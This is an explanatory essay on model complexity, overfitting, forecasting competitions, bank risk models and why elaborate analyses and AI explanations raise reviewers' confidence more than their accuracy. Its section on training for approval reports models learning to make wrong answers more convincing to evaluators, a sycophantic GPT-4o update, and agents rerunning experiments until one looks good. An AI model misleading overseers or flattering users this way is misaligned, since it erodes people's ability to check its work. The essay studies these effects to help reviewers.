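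Most results were less extreme than that range implies. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, who later gave the task to AI agents, looked at 20 of the human teams, chosen at random (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026). With each team weighted equally, 59% of the models produced an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, 22% a significant negative effect and 19% a significant positive one. Some of the spread is legitimate, because the teams could choose different measures of immigration and of support for social policy.

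Breznau and his colleagues recorded the decisions that each team made and checked how well those decisions predicted its estimates. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained, so a reader could not have predicted a team's answer from a list of its main methods. Since every team had the same data, the differences must have come from something the teams did, possibly combinations of choices or details too small to record.

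The teams' conclusions were only loosely tied to their estimates. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. A reanalysis they cite also linked researchers' earlier views to their choice of models and their reported conclusions.

This experiment had no answer key, so it cannot show which teams were right.

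### Whether better designs solved the problem

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied to Leamer in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argued that showing how results change with the model had helped but had not transformed the field. They credited the big improvement to better research designs, meaning real experiments and *natural experiments*, where an accident or a rule assigns people almost at random.

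LaLonde's results support them. The choice of model mattered far less when the jobs were assigned at random. With randomized controls, all seven of his standard regression methods put the effect on men between $662 and $897, a spread of $235. With controls from the household survey, the same seven methods were as much as $16,000 apart.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a study of Massachusetts lottery players that compared winners of prizes of different sizes. The winners' earnings in earlier years gave little sign of bias. The study had six years of these earnings, which allowed much stronger placebo tests than LaLonde's data do.

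A good design does not stop specification search. Simmons and colleagues produced false positives in simulated experiments by making a few ordinary choices. For many questions, nobody can run an experiment. Breznau's teams had surveys from different countries, and their answers still diverged after four decades of progress in econometrics.

Leamer also worried that economists would treat random assignment as a charm. The economist Chris Blattman quotes his warning that students might "wave a clove of garlic and chant 'randomization'". Leamer argued that a result from one experiment may not apply elsewhere. The job-training data show this problem. The experimental estimate for men was $886, $1,794 or $306, depending on which trainees the researchers kept. Some of that variation is probably chance.

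Angrist and Pischke are right about what helped most, I think it is fair to say, though model complexity deserves some credit too.

### What economists see in a regression table

LaLonde, Imbens and Xu, and the software testers all measured accuracy but not anyone's confidence. Leamer gave no data on confidence, but he thought economists had largely stopped believing one another's analyses. That would mean that making regressions easier to run had made readers less confident.

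The closest measurement is in *The illusion of predictability* (2012), where Soyer and Hogarth tested how 257 academic economists interpreted regression results. An earlier version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), gives the details. The economists saw a regression of a payoff, Y, on a costly choice, X, based on 1,000 observations. Each extra unit of X raised Y by about 1 on average, with a standard error of only 0.033. For one question, they had to say how large X must be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive payoff.

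The small standard error describes the average effect, but individual payoffs varied much more. Their standard deviation was 40.78, and the regression accounted for half of their variance, so the unexplained part had a standard deviation of 40.78 × √0.5, or about 29. For a 95% chance of a positive payoff, the predicted payoff must be 1.645 × 29, or about 48, which requires an X of about 47.

Most of the economists who saw a standard regression table answered that a value of X below 10 was enough for a 95% chance of a positive payoff. The chance is about 64% at X = 10 and lower for smaller values, so they overestimated it by at least 31 percentage points.

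Other economists saw a version in which the payoffs varied more and the right answer was about 82. Soyer and Hogarth also varied the format. The table gives the share of answers below 10:

| What the economists saw | Right answer 47 | Right answer 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression table | 72% | 67% |
| Regression table, graph and size of the unexplained variation | 61% | 41% |
| Graph only | 3% | 7% |

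Adding a graph helped somewhat, but removing the regression table helped far more. When shown both, many economists apparently relied on the coefficients and paid little attention to the scatter of points.

Among economists who saw a regression table, professors and frequent users of regression did no better than others. Econometricians did better, but only about half of them answered correctly, compared with 35% overall.

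Only 9% of the economists whom Soyer and Hogarth invited completed the survey, and those who did may not be typical. The survey's questions also differ from the ones economists usually use regressions to answer, which concern average effects. But a person deciding whether to spend another year at school, or a manager deciding whether to cut a price, needs to know how much the outcome could vary. Journal articles often left this out. Soyer and Hogarth looked at 111 articles with linear regressions in four leading journals, and only 10 reported the size of the unexplained variation directly, while only 42 included a scatter plot.

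Most of the economists who saw only a graph complained that they had too little information, and some said they could only guess without the coefficients. The graph-only group finished in about six minutes on average, compared with about eleven for those who had only the regression table, and their answers were much more accurate. Soyer and Hogarth did not ask anyone to rate their confidence, so these complaints are the only sign that the economists who saw only the graph trusted their answers less.

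## What complexity did in forecasting and quantitative finance

Someone who forecasts next month's sales can check the forecast when the month ends, whereas econometricians seldom find out whether an estimate was right. Researchers have used forecast outcomes for decades to compare simple and complex methods.

### Ninety-seven comparisons

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method did at least as well as the complex one. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

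Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has and however much work went into it. By this definition, simple methods include averaging several forecasts, adjusting sales for the season, and a model of American presidential elections that adds up 27 variables with equal weights. The election model's errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical regression model, although it had far more variables. The regressions probably did worse because they estimated a separate weight for each variable from a small number of elections.

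The choice of studies also leaves room for doubt. Green and Armstrong searched by keyword, followed up references and repeatedly asked other researchers for evidence in favour of complexity. But they decided themselves which method in each pair was the simple one. They added few of the studies that others suggested, mostly because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. Several of the papers came from the journal issue on simplicity that they were introducing, and one research team disputed their reading of its neural-network results. Green and Armstrong describe their assessments as crude and do not claim to have found every study.

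The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how the next complex method will do. The evidence is more persuasive for small datasets. In one comparison, researchers used 34 earlier broadcasts to forecast television audiences for 12 sporting events. A regression with one variable had errors 37% smaller than regressions with two or three variables.

### Forecasting competitions

Spyros Makridakis published the results of his first forecasting competition in 1982 and has organised five more. Entrants forecast values they haven't seen, so nobody can choose a method by looking at the answers.

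Simple methods did well at first, but complex methods won the fourth and fifth competitions. Green and Armstrong calculate that the simplest methods had errors 34% smaller than the complex ones in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second and 1% smaller in the third, in 2000. They suggest the gap closed because entrants had learnt which complex methods failed badly and stopped submitting them.

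| Competition | What entrants forecast | Simple baseline | Entrants who beat it | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series, mostly economic and business data | Average of three simple methods | About a third | Close to 10% |
| M5 (2020) | Walmart's daily sales | Exponential smoothing | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| M6 (2022–23) | How 100 stocks and funds would rank by return | Equal chances for every rank | 23.3% | 2.2%, among teams that also beat the baseline portfolio |

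All six M4 entries that used only machine learning did worse than the baseline, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with *exponential smoothing*, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. Green and Armstrong would count simple averages of this kind as simple methods, so M4 only partly contradicts them.

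The M5 results contradict them more directly. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, and 5,507 teams forecast the next 28 days. The winner averaged the forecasts of several machine-learning models, each built from hundreds of small decision trees. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that this entry beat exponential smoothing by 22.4% and that each of the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by more than 14%.

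Most teams, however, would have done better with exponential smoothing. More than half did worse than the "naive" forecast, which simply repeats the latest value. Even the top 50 teams' gains depended heavily on what they were forecasting. They beat exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales, but by only 3% for individual products, which is the forecast a manager needs when deciding how much of a product to send to one shop.

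Many teams also misjudged their own work. Makridakis and colleagues found that 672 teams made at least one submission that beat exponential smoothing, but only 415 of them chose such a submission as their final entry. The other 257 probably relied on misleading scores from their own tests. Some may have had no way to tell which submission was better, because a team that submits 20 forecasts can easily get one good one by luck. Other researchers later reran leading M5 approaches on different periods of the same data and found that the approaches were not consistently as accurate.

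M6 moved to financial markets. Each month for a year, teams estimated the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would rank in each fifth by return, and they submitted a portfolio. The baseline forecast gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and the baseline portfolio divided money equally among the assets.

In the M6 competition, 38 of the 163 teams that entered at the start beat the baseline forecast, 47 beat the baseline portfolio after adjusting for risk, and 11 beat both. The average team that submitted its own portfolio lost 3.1%, while the equal-weight portfolio gained 0.5%. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) found almost no correlation between a team's forecasting accuracy and its investment performance (*r* = 0.04). A more accurate forecast may therefore not improve decisions based on it.

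### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters have gained much more from complex models. Google DeepMind trained an AI model on decades of worldwide weather data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical storms. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, calculated that the DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions in 2025 missed by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the US government's main global weather model.

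The advantage continued in 2026. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately at five days and their strength about as accurately. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives people in a storm's path an extra day to prepare.

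### Optimized portfolios and equal weights

Financial markets are a harder test for complex models. Portfolio optimization is a standard method for deciding how much money to put into each asset. The investor estimates each asset's average return, how much its returns vary and how closely they move with those of every other asset. A computer then finds the mix with the highest *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A portfolio that beats the safe return by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

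*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing models with equal weights on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than equal weights. On a dataset of American industry sectors, the basic optimized portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to build it and 0.08 on later data. The equally weighted portfolio had a ratio of 0.19.

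The models failed mainly because average returns are very hard to estimate. Suppose two shares both have a true average return of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After five years, the standard error of each measured average is 20/√5, or about 9 points, so one share could easily average 17% and the other −1%. The model would then put most of the money into the first share, although the two are equally good. With 25 assets, the model needs estimates of 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances.

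Using figures typical of American shares, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually have 60 to 120 months.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the test was unfair to optimization because it estimated average returns from short, recent periods. When the paper used longer histories or assumed plausible returns, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights. The two findings are compatible because optimization can help when its inputs are sensible, but five or ten years of past returns are not enough to supply them.

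### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors often judge a strategy by a *backtest*, which calculates how it would have performed in the past. Backtests take almost no effort to run, so specification search is easy. In finance, it is also easy to calculate how good a worthless strategy can look in a backtest.

Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. If its yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ, their average over *y* years has a standard error of σ/√*y*. The estimated Sharpe ratio is this average divided by σ, so its standard error is about 1/√*y*, or 0.45 for five years.

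Now suppose the analyst tries *N* independent strategies, all worthless. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one standard normal draw falls below *x*, the chance that all *N* fall below it is Φ(*x*)^*N*. The average of the highest draw is approximately

(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For 45 strategies, this gives 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24 standard deviations. Dividing by √5 gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.0, which many investors would consider good.

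| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years | Expected best, ten years | Chance that the best exceeds 1, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 44% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | Over 99% |

The formula and the 45-trial example come from Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu's *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). They call the problem *backtest overfitting* and want analysts to disclose how many strategies they tried. Without that number, nobody can judge how impressive a Sharpe ratio of 1 is. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that rerun an experiment until one run looks good.

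Real strategies are rarely independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best result among 45 strategies is multiplied by √0.5, which lowers it from 1.0 to about 0.7.

The calculation also helps interpret the results of M6, where the best portfolios gained around 30%. If 148 independent portfolios all had a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best one would be expected to have an annual ratio of about 2.7 after one year. The winners may have been skilful, but one year of results isn't enough to establish that.

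*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) compared the backtests of 215 strategies that banks sold to investors with their later live performance. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73%. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. One possible reason is that a complex strategy has more settings to adjust, so its designers can try more versions. Market conditions may also have been less favourable in the live period, but that alone would not explain why the ratios of complex strategies fell further.

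### More parameters than observations

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou challenged the usual advice to keep financial models small. They predicted the American stock market's monthly return from 15 variables, such as interest rates and dividend yields. They turned these into as many as 12,000 new variables by applying random mathematical functions, then fitted a model to as little as 12 months of data. The strategies based on these forecasts generally performed better with more variables.

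A model with 12,000 variables and 12 months of data can overfit by matching every past return exactly. Countless sets of coefficients would produce that match, and Kelly and his colleagues used *ridge regression*, which penalises large coefficients. As the number of variables grows, each coefficient can be smaller, so the forecasts become less erratic. The extra variables also let the model represent more complicated patterns. Kelly and his colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with the right penalty, a larger model predicts better. They also reported the same pattern in bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares.

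Stefan Nagel showed in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) that, with so many variables and such short histories, the model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with more weight on months that resemble the present. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The forecast therefore rises when recent returns were good. Traders call this *momentum*, and it takes one line of arithmetic to calculate. The model's positions are also smaller when its variables are volatile.

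Nagel then built artificial data in which good months tended to precede bad ones. A model that learned from the data should have switched to betting against recent returns, but this one kept following momentum and performed poorly. It had succeeded on real data because this kind of momentum happened to work in the American market.

Daniel Buncic's *Simplified* (2025) instead criticizes the original models for having no constant term. This forced them to predict a return of zero when all the variables were zero, although shares have gained on average. Buncic traced the apparent benefit of complexity largely to this restriction and to the way the researchers combined results from many random draws. Without those two choices, simpler models did at least as well as complex ones.

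Kelly and Malamud defended their work in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). Neither criticism refutes their theorem, which undermines the common rule of thumb that a model with more parameters than observations must predict badly. But the stock-market result is weak evidence that using 12,000 variables captured anything a simple momentum rule would have missed.

### Where complexity has paid

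Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020) uses much more data and gives a better idea of when large financial models help. They predicted the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American stocks over six decades. They measured accuracy by out-of-sample *R*², the share of the variation in new returns that a model predicts. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting zero every time.

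| Model | Out-of-sample *R*² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, three predictors | 0.16% |
| Ordinary regression, more than 900 predictors | −3.46% |
| Neural network, same predictors | 0.40% |

Adding 900 predictors to an ordinary regression made it useless, but a neural network with the same predictors was the most accurate of the three models. The neural network could capture more complicated relationships, but its designers also constrained it far more by penalising large coefficients, stopping training when accuracy on separate data got worse, and averaging several versions of the network.

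The other successes have similar features. M5's winner averaged several models that learned from thousands of related products at once, and the DeepMind model learned from storms all over the world. By contrast, the regressions in the television study used data from 34 broadcasts, and the optimized portfolios relied on five or ten years of returns.

The patterns also have to last. The physics of hurricanes is the same every season, and shoppers buy more on weekends year after year. But when investors discover a profitable pattern in share prices, they trade on it, which tends to make the pattern disappear. This may be why the best M6 forecasts improved so little on equal chances, even though the teams had as much market data as they could collect.

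Finally, the builders of successful models could check them repeatedly against outcomes they had not used to build them. Hurricane forecasters, for example, can test their models on each new storm. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. They still suggest that a sales forecast built from several years of data on thousands of products has a good chance of beating a plain average, while one built from sixteen weekly totals probably does not.

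### Banks' own risk models

The model builders in the cases so far mostly wanted accurate answers, but banks had a reason to want low estimates of risk. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a lower estimate meant they needed less capital. On a typical €100 million corporate loan, cutting the estimate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the required capital from about €7.4 million to €5.6 million.

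*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared the default rates that German banks' models predicted with the actual rates. The predictions were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based rules required less capital than loans under the simpler standard rules, which set capital by broad category, but they defaulted more often.

Complexity alone does not explain this, because honest mistakes in a complex model could go in either direction. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, so their lending staff apparently knew that these loans were riskier than the official estimates implied. A model built on calm years would underestimate defaults in a financial crisis, but that would not explain the higher interest. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018)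 similarly found that when several American banks had lent to the same borrower, the banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

Complexity probably made the bias easier to hide, since a model with many adjustable parts gives its builder many defensible ways to lower an estimate. But the German study did not include banks that had the same incentive and used simple models, so it cannot show how much complexity contributed. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a limit that applies whatever the cause. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank cannot use its models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give.

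### What regulators ask of model reviewers

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on reviewing bank models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that reviewers should have enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it after the bank starts using it. Developers may also test the model on data from outside the sample or from a later period. The regulators regard complexity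 as a source of risk and expect more rigorous testing of models that are more complex or more important to the bank.

A reviewer can compare a model's output with outcomes without understanding the model, which makes this check especially useful. If a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 1% chance of default, about 100 should default. If defaults were independent, that number would typically vary by about 10, so 150 defaults would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. But defaults bunch together in recessions, so a fair test needs several years of data or a comparison with similar loans.

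The guidance has large gaps. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is not enforceable and will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, despite the high error rates auditors have found in spreadsheets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which regulators consider too new and fast-changing. Regulators can still act against a bank if its poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

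On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the AI gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. Examiners may judge a system by how much harm it could do, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments could therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that helps staff draft internal documents.

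According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no new requirements for banks but suggests that they may adapt principles from ordinary model validation to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Those principles were written for models that a reviewer can test repeatedly, whereas an agent's one-off report gives the reviewer a single answer, often long before there is an outcome to compare it with.

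## Why elaborate analyses persuade reviewers, and how to judge before being persuaded

A reviewer who has no outcome to check an agent's report against must judge the report by reading it. But experiments since the 1960s have found that people's confidence usually rises faster than their accuracy as they learn more about a case.

### Case histories, horse races and football

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated their chance of being right. Guessing would have scored 20%. From the first instalment to the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

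Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers. From a list of 88 variables about horses' past performance, each handicapper chose the 5 he would most like to have, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. He then predicted races with ten horses, first with 5 variables and then with more. Collins, in *Additional information*, gives these results for picking the winner:

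| Variables available | Winners picked | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | Over 30% |

*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) quotes Slovic's warning that the flat average for accuracy is somewhat misleading. Given more variables, three handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. They also changed their rankings more when they ranked the same horses a second time.

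The extra variables may have been less useful, since each handicapper had already picked the five he wanted most. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, point to a different cause. In one of their three studies, people who knew college football well predicted games from statistics, without knowing which teams were playing (also described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). As the number of statistics rose from 6 to 30, their confidence rose from about 69% to nearly 80%, while their accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of a statistical model with the same information rose from 56% to 71%. The additional statistics were therefore useful, but people could not combine them well and did not allow for this when judging how confident to be.

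Extra information can make predictions worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score. The half who also saw the teams' names were more confident and less accurate.

The pattern has exceptions. In a 1986 experiment, people who had more information about a quantity made better estimates and gave wider ranges, so they became less overconfident. Collins notes that accuracy improves on some problems, though confidence generally rises faster.

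### Longer explanations of AI answers

Steyvers and colleagues found much the same with AI answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers asked each AI model for a long version with no word limit, a short version in as few words as possible, and a third version with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". With GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34, while the third version had about 9. In all, 179 people each rated 40 answers.

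Adding a short explanation had a clearer effect than lengthening it. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was over 100 for adding one and 25 for lengthening it. For discrimination it was 0.23, so the data fit "no difference" about four times better than a difference.

The models' ordinary explanations left out useful information about how reliable their answers were. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people who read those explanations. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the probabilities, with "I am not sure" on the doubtful answers, people were better at telling which answers were correct.

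Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An expert reviewer might do better, although Slovic's handicappers were experts too.

Confident wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked AI models in five languages to say how sure they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong, and two smaller models did much worse. They cite earlier evidence that people rely on plain statements even more than on those with phrases such as "I'm certain". A report that leaves out its uncertainties may therefore be especially persuasive.

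### Newer experiments with AI explanations

No one seems to have directly repeated the length experiment with current models. Newer experiments have tested whether explanations help at all, with mixed results.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of explanations on the accuracy or calibration of 320 participants. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The three kinds of explanation were about equally long, so the experiment did not test the effect of length.

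People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not improve. An unplanned analysis suggests this was because the explanations led them to follow wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as right ones.

The finding on calibration is narrower than it may sound. Marusich and colleagues measured how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy from one choice to the next. That is closer to discrimination, or how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, than to the gap between their overall confidence and accuracy. Participants also learnt after every choice whether they had been right, which may have kept their confidence in check, but overseers rarely get such quick feedback.

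In Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, the readers were AI models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 looked at forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, estimated how large each forecast's error was, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One experiment included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week's forecast:

| What the AI reader saw | Right answers | Average confidence |
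|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and an explanation of another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The real explanations raised confidence by a statistically significant amount, and the placebo's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the other four experiments, explanations changed average confidence very little.

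The researchers also made some forecasts unreliable by corrupting the input data. The AI readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one, because the explanations described the corrupted data as if nothing were wrong. This is worrying for anyone who uses one AI model to review another's report, but it is only indirect evidence about people.

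Explanations can help people a lot. In the 2026 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, written rationales improved people's answers to law-school admission questions, but explanations did not help with visual puzzles. One possible reason is that a reader can check a logical argument line by line. By contrast, a reader cannot tell from even a well-written explanation whether a particular student passed a course.

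### Complex writing as a lost signal

Reviewers have long had some reason to treat complex, polished writing as a sign of careful work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) and found that such writing is no longer a sign of careful work in papers written with AI.

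They measured complexity with the Flesch reading-ease score:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A lower score means more complex writing. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60. With 30 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, it scores about 16. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the research, and an AI model can lower the score of any text in seconds.

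Among preprints apparently written without AI, the more complex ones were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among those apparently written with AI, the more complex ones were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

Polish can stop being evidence of a careful analyst when AI makes it easy to produce. Suppose half of all analysts are careful, and 80% of the careful ones but only 30% of the careless ones write polished reports. A polished report then has a 73% chance of coming from a careful analyst. If AI lets 95% of both groups write polished reports, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for a report picked at random. For polish to count against a report, careless analysts must produce it more often than careful ones, or reviewers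 must dislike the way AI writes.

The reviewers gave the complex AI-assisted papers lower scores, so the complex writing apparently did not fool them. The study shows that the old shortcut of judging a paper by the complexity of its writing no longer works. Its evidence is limited, however, because the researchers inferred AI use from abstracts alone and their data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and AI research agents arrived. They also do not claim that AI caused the reversal.

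Two other studies complicate the picture:

- Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, examined 69,209 health informatics papers. Over equal periods after publication, AI-assisted papers had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in citations. But the papers were all in an index of published research, so any that reviewers had rejected for good were missing. Feng and his colleagues also compared AI-assisted papers with other papers, without asking whether the complex ones were worse.
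- Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found that clearer writing went with acceptance. This is hard to square with the success of complex papers written without AI, although long words and sentences do not always make a text unclear.

Jung and colleagues also found that longer replies to reviewers were associated with acceptance, but only for papers with low or borderline scores. The length itself may have impressed the reviewers, or the longer replies may have answered more of their objections.

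### Training for approval

AI models may write persuasively partly because developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human evaluators approve of. If evaluators sometimes miss errors, a model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its errors more convincing.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. If the model were right 60% of the time, its approval rate would rise to 64%. If it were still right only half the time, but its wrong answers were convincing enough that evaluators approved 60% of them, the rate would rise to 70%. Training on approval alone would therefore favour making the wrong answers more convincing.

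Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen in practice. Their evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After the model was trained, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rathi and colleagues cite a suggestion that training on people's preferences also encourages confident wording, because people like it.

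Developers also train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, for instance by running tests on a program, so the reward does not depend on persuading anyone. But a computer can rarely check whether an analyst has drawn the right conclusion from messy sales data, and it is unclear how much the older problem affects current models.

### Reading a report in stages

An overseer can guard against persuasive writing by making some judgments before reading it. Suppose the agent's forty-page report recommends cutting the price of the coffee grinder in every shop. The cut pays for itself only if it raises sales by at least 2%. The manager could read the report like this:

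1. Before opening it, she writes down her own estimate. Earlier price cuts raised sales by 0% to 3%, so she guesses 1.5% and gives a 40% chance that this one reached 2%.
2. She asks a colleague to copy out the estimates from all twelve models, with their confidence intervals and no explanation. Eleven are between 0 and 2%, and one is 4%. Her confidence falls to 35%.
3. She writes down a provisional decision, which is to run another trial, and what would change it. She would need a good reason to believe the one model that reaches 4%.
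4. She reads the rest and records her confidence again. It is now 80%, high enough for her to cut the price everywhere. If she cannot point to the reason she asked for, she goes back to 35% and runs the trial.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies.

Writing down an estimate before reading an analysis has the best support. Lukassen and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", making people think for themselves before they accept advice. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice under such designs, one of which had them decide before seeing the advice. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* offers indirect support, since people who thought about the details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to the information that mattered most.

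Some evidence also supports the manager's use of earlier price cuts. In a two-year forecasting tournament, a training course that taught people to start from similar past cases improved their accuracy, though the course taught other techniques too.

People tend to give their own opinions too much weight and other people's advice too little, so once the manager commits to an estimate, she could dismiss a good analysis because it disagrees with her guess. Writing down what would change her mind may help.

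The evidence for looking at results before reading the rationale is weaker. In the unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who also read an explanation. The economists in Soyer and Hogarth's survey also did much better with a graph alone than with a graph and a regression table. But neither experiment compared reading the results first with reading the explanation first.

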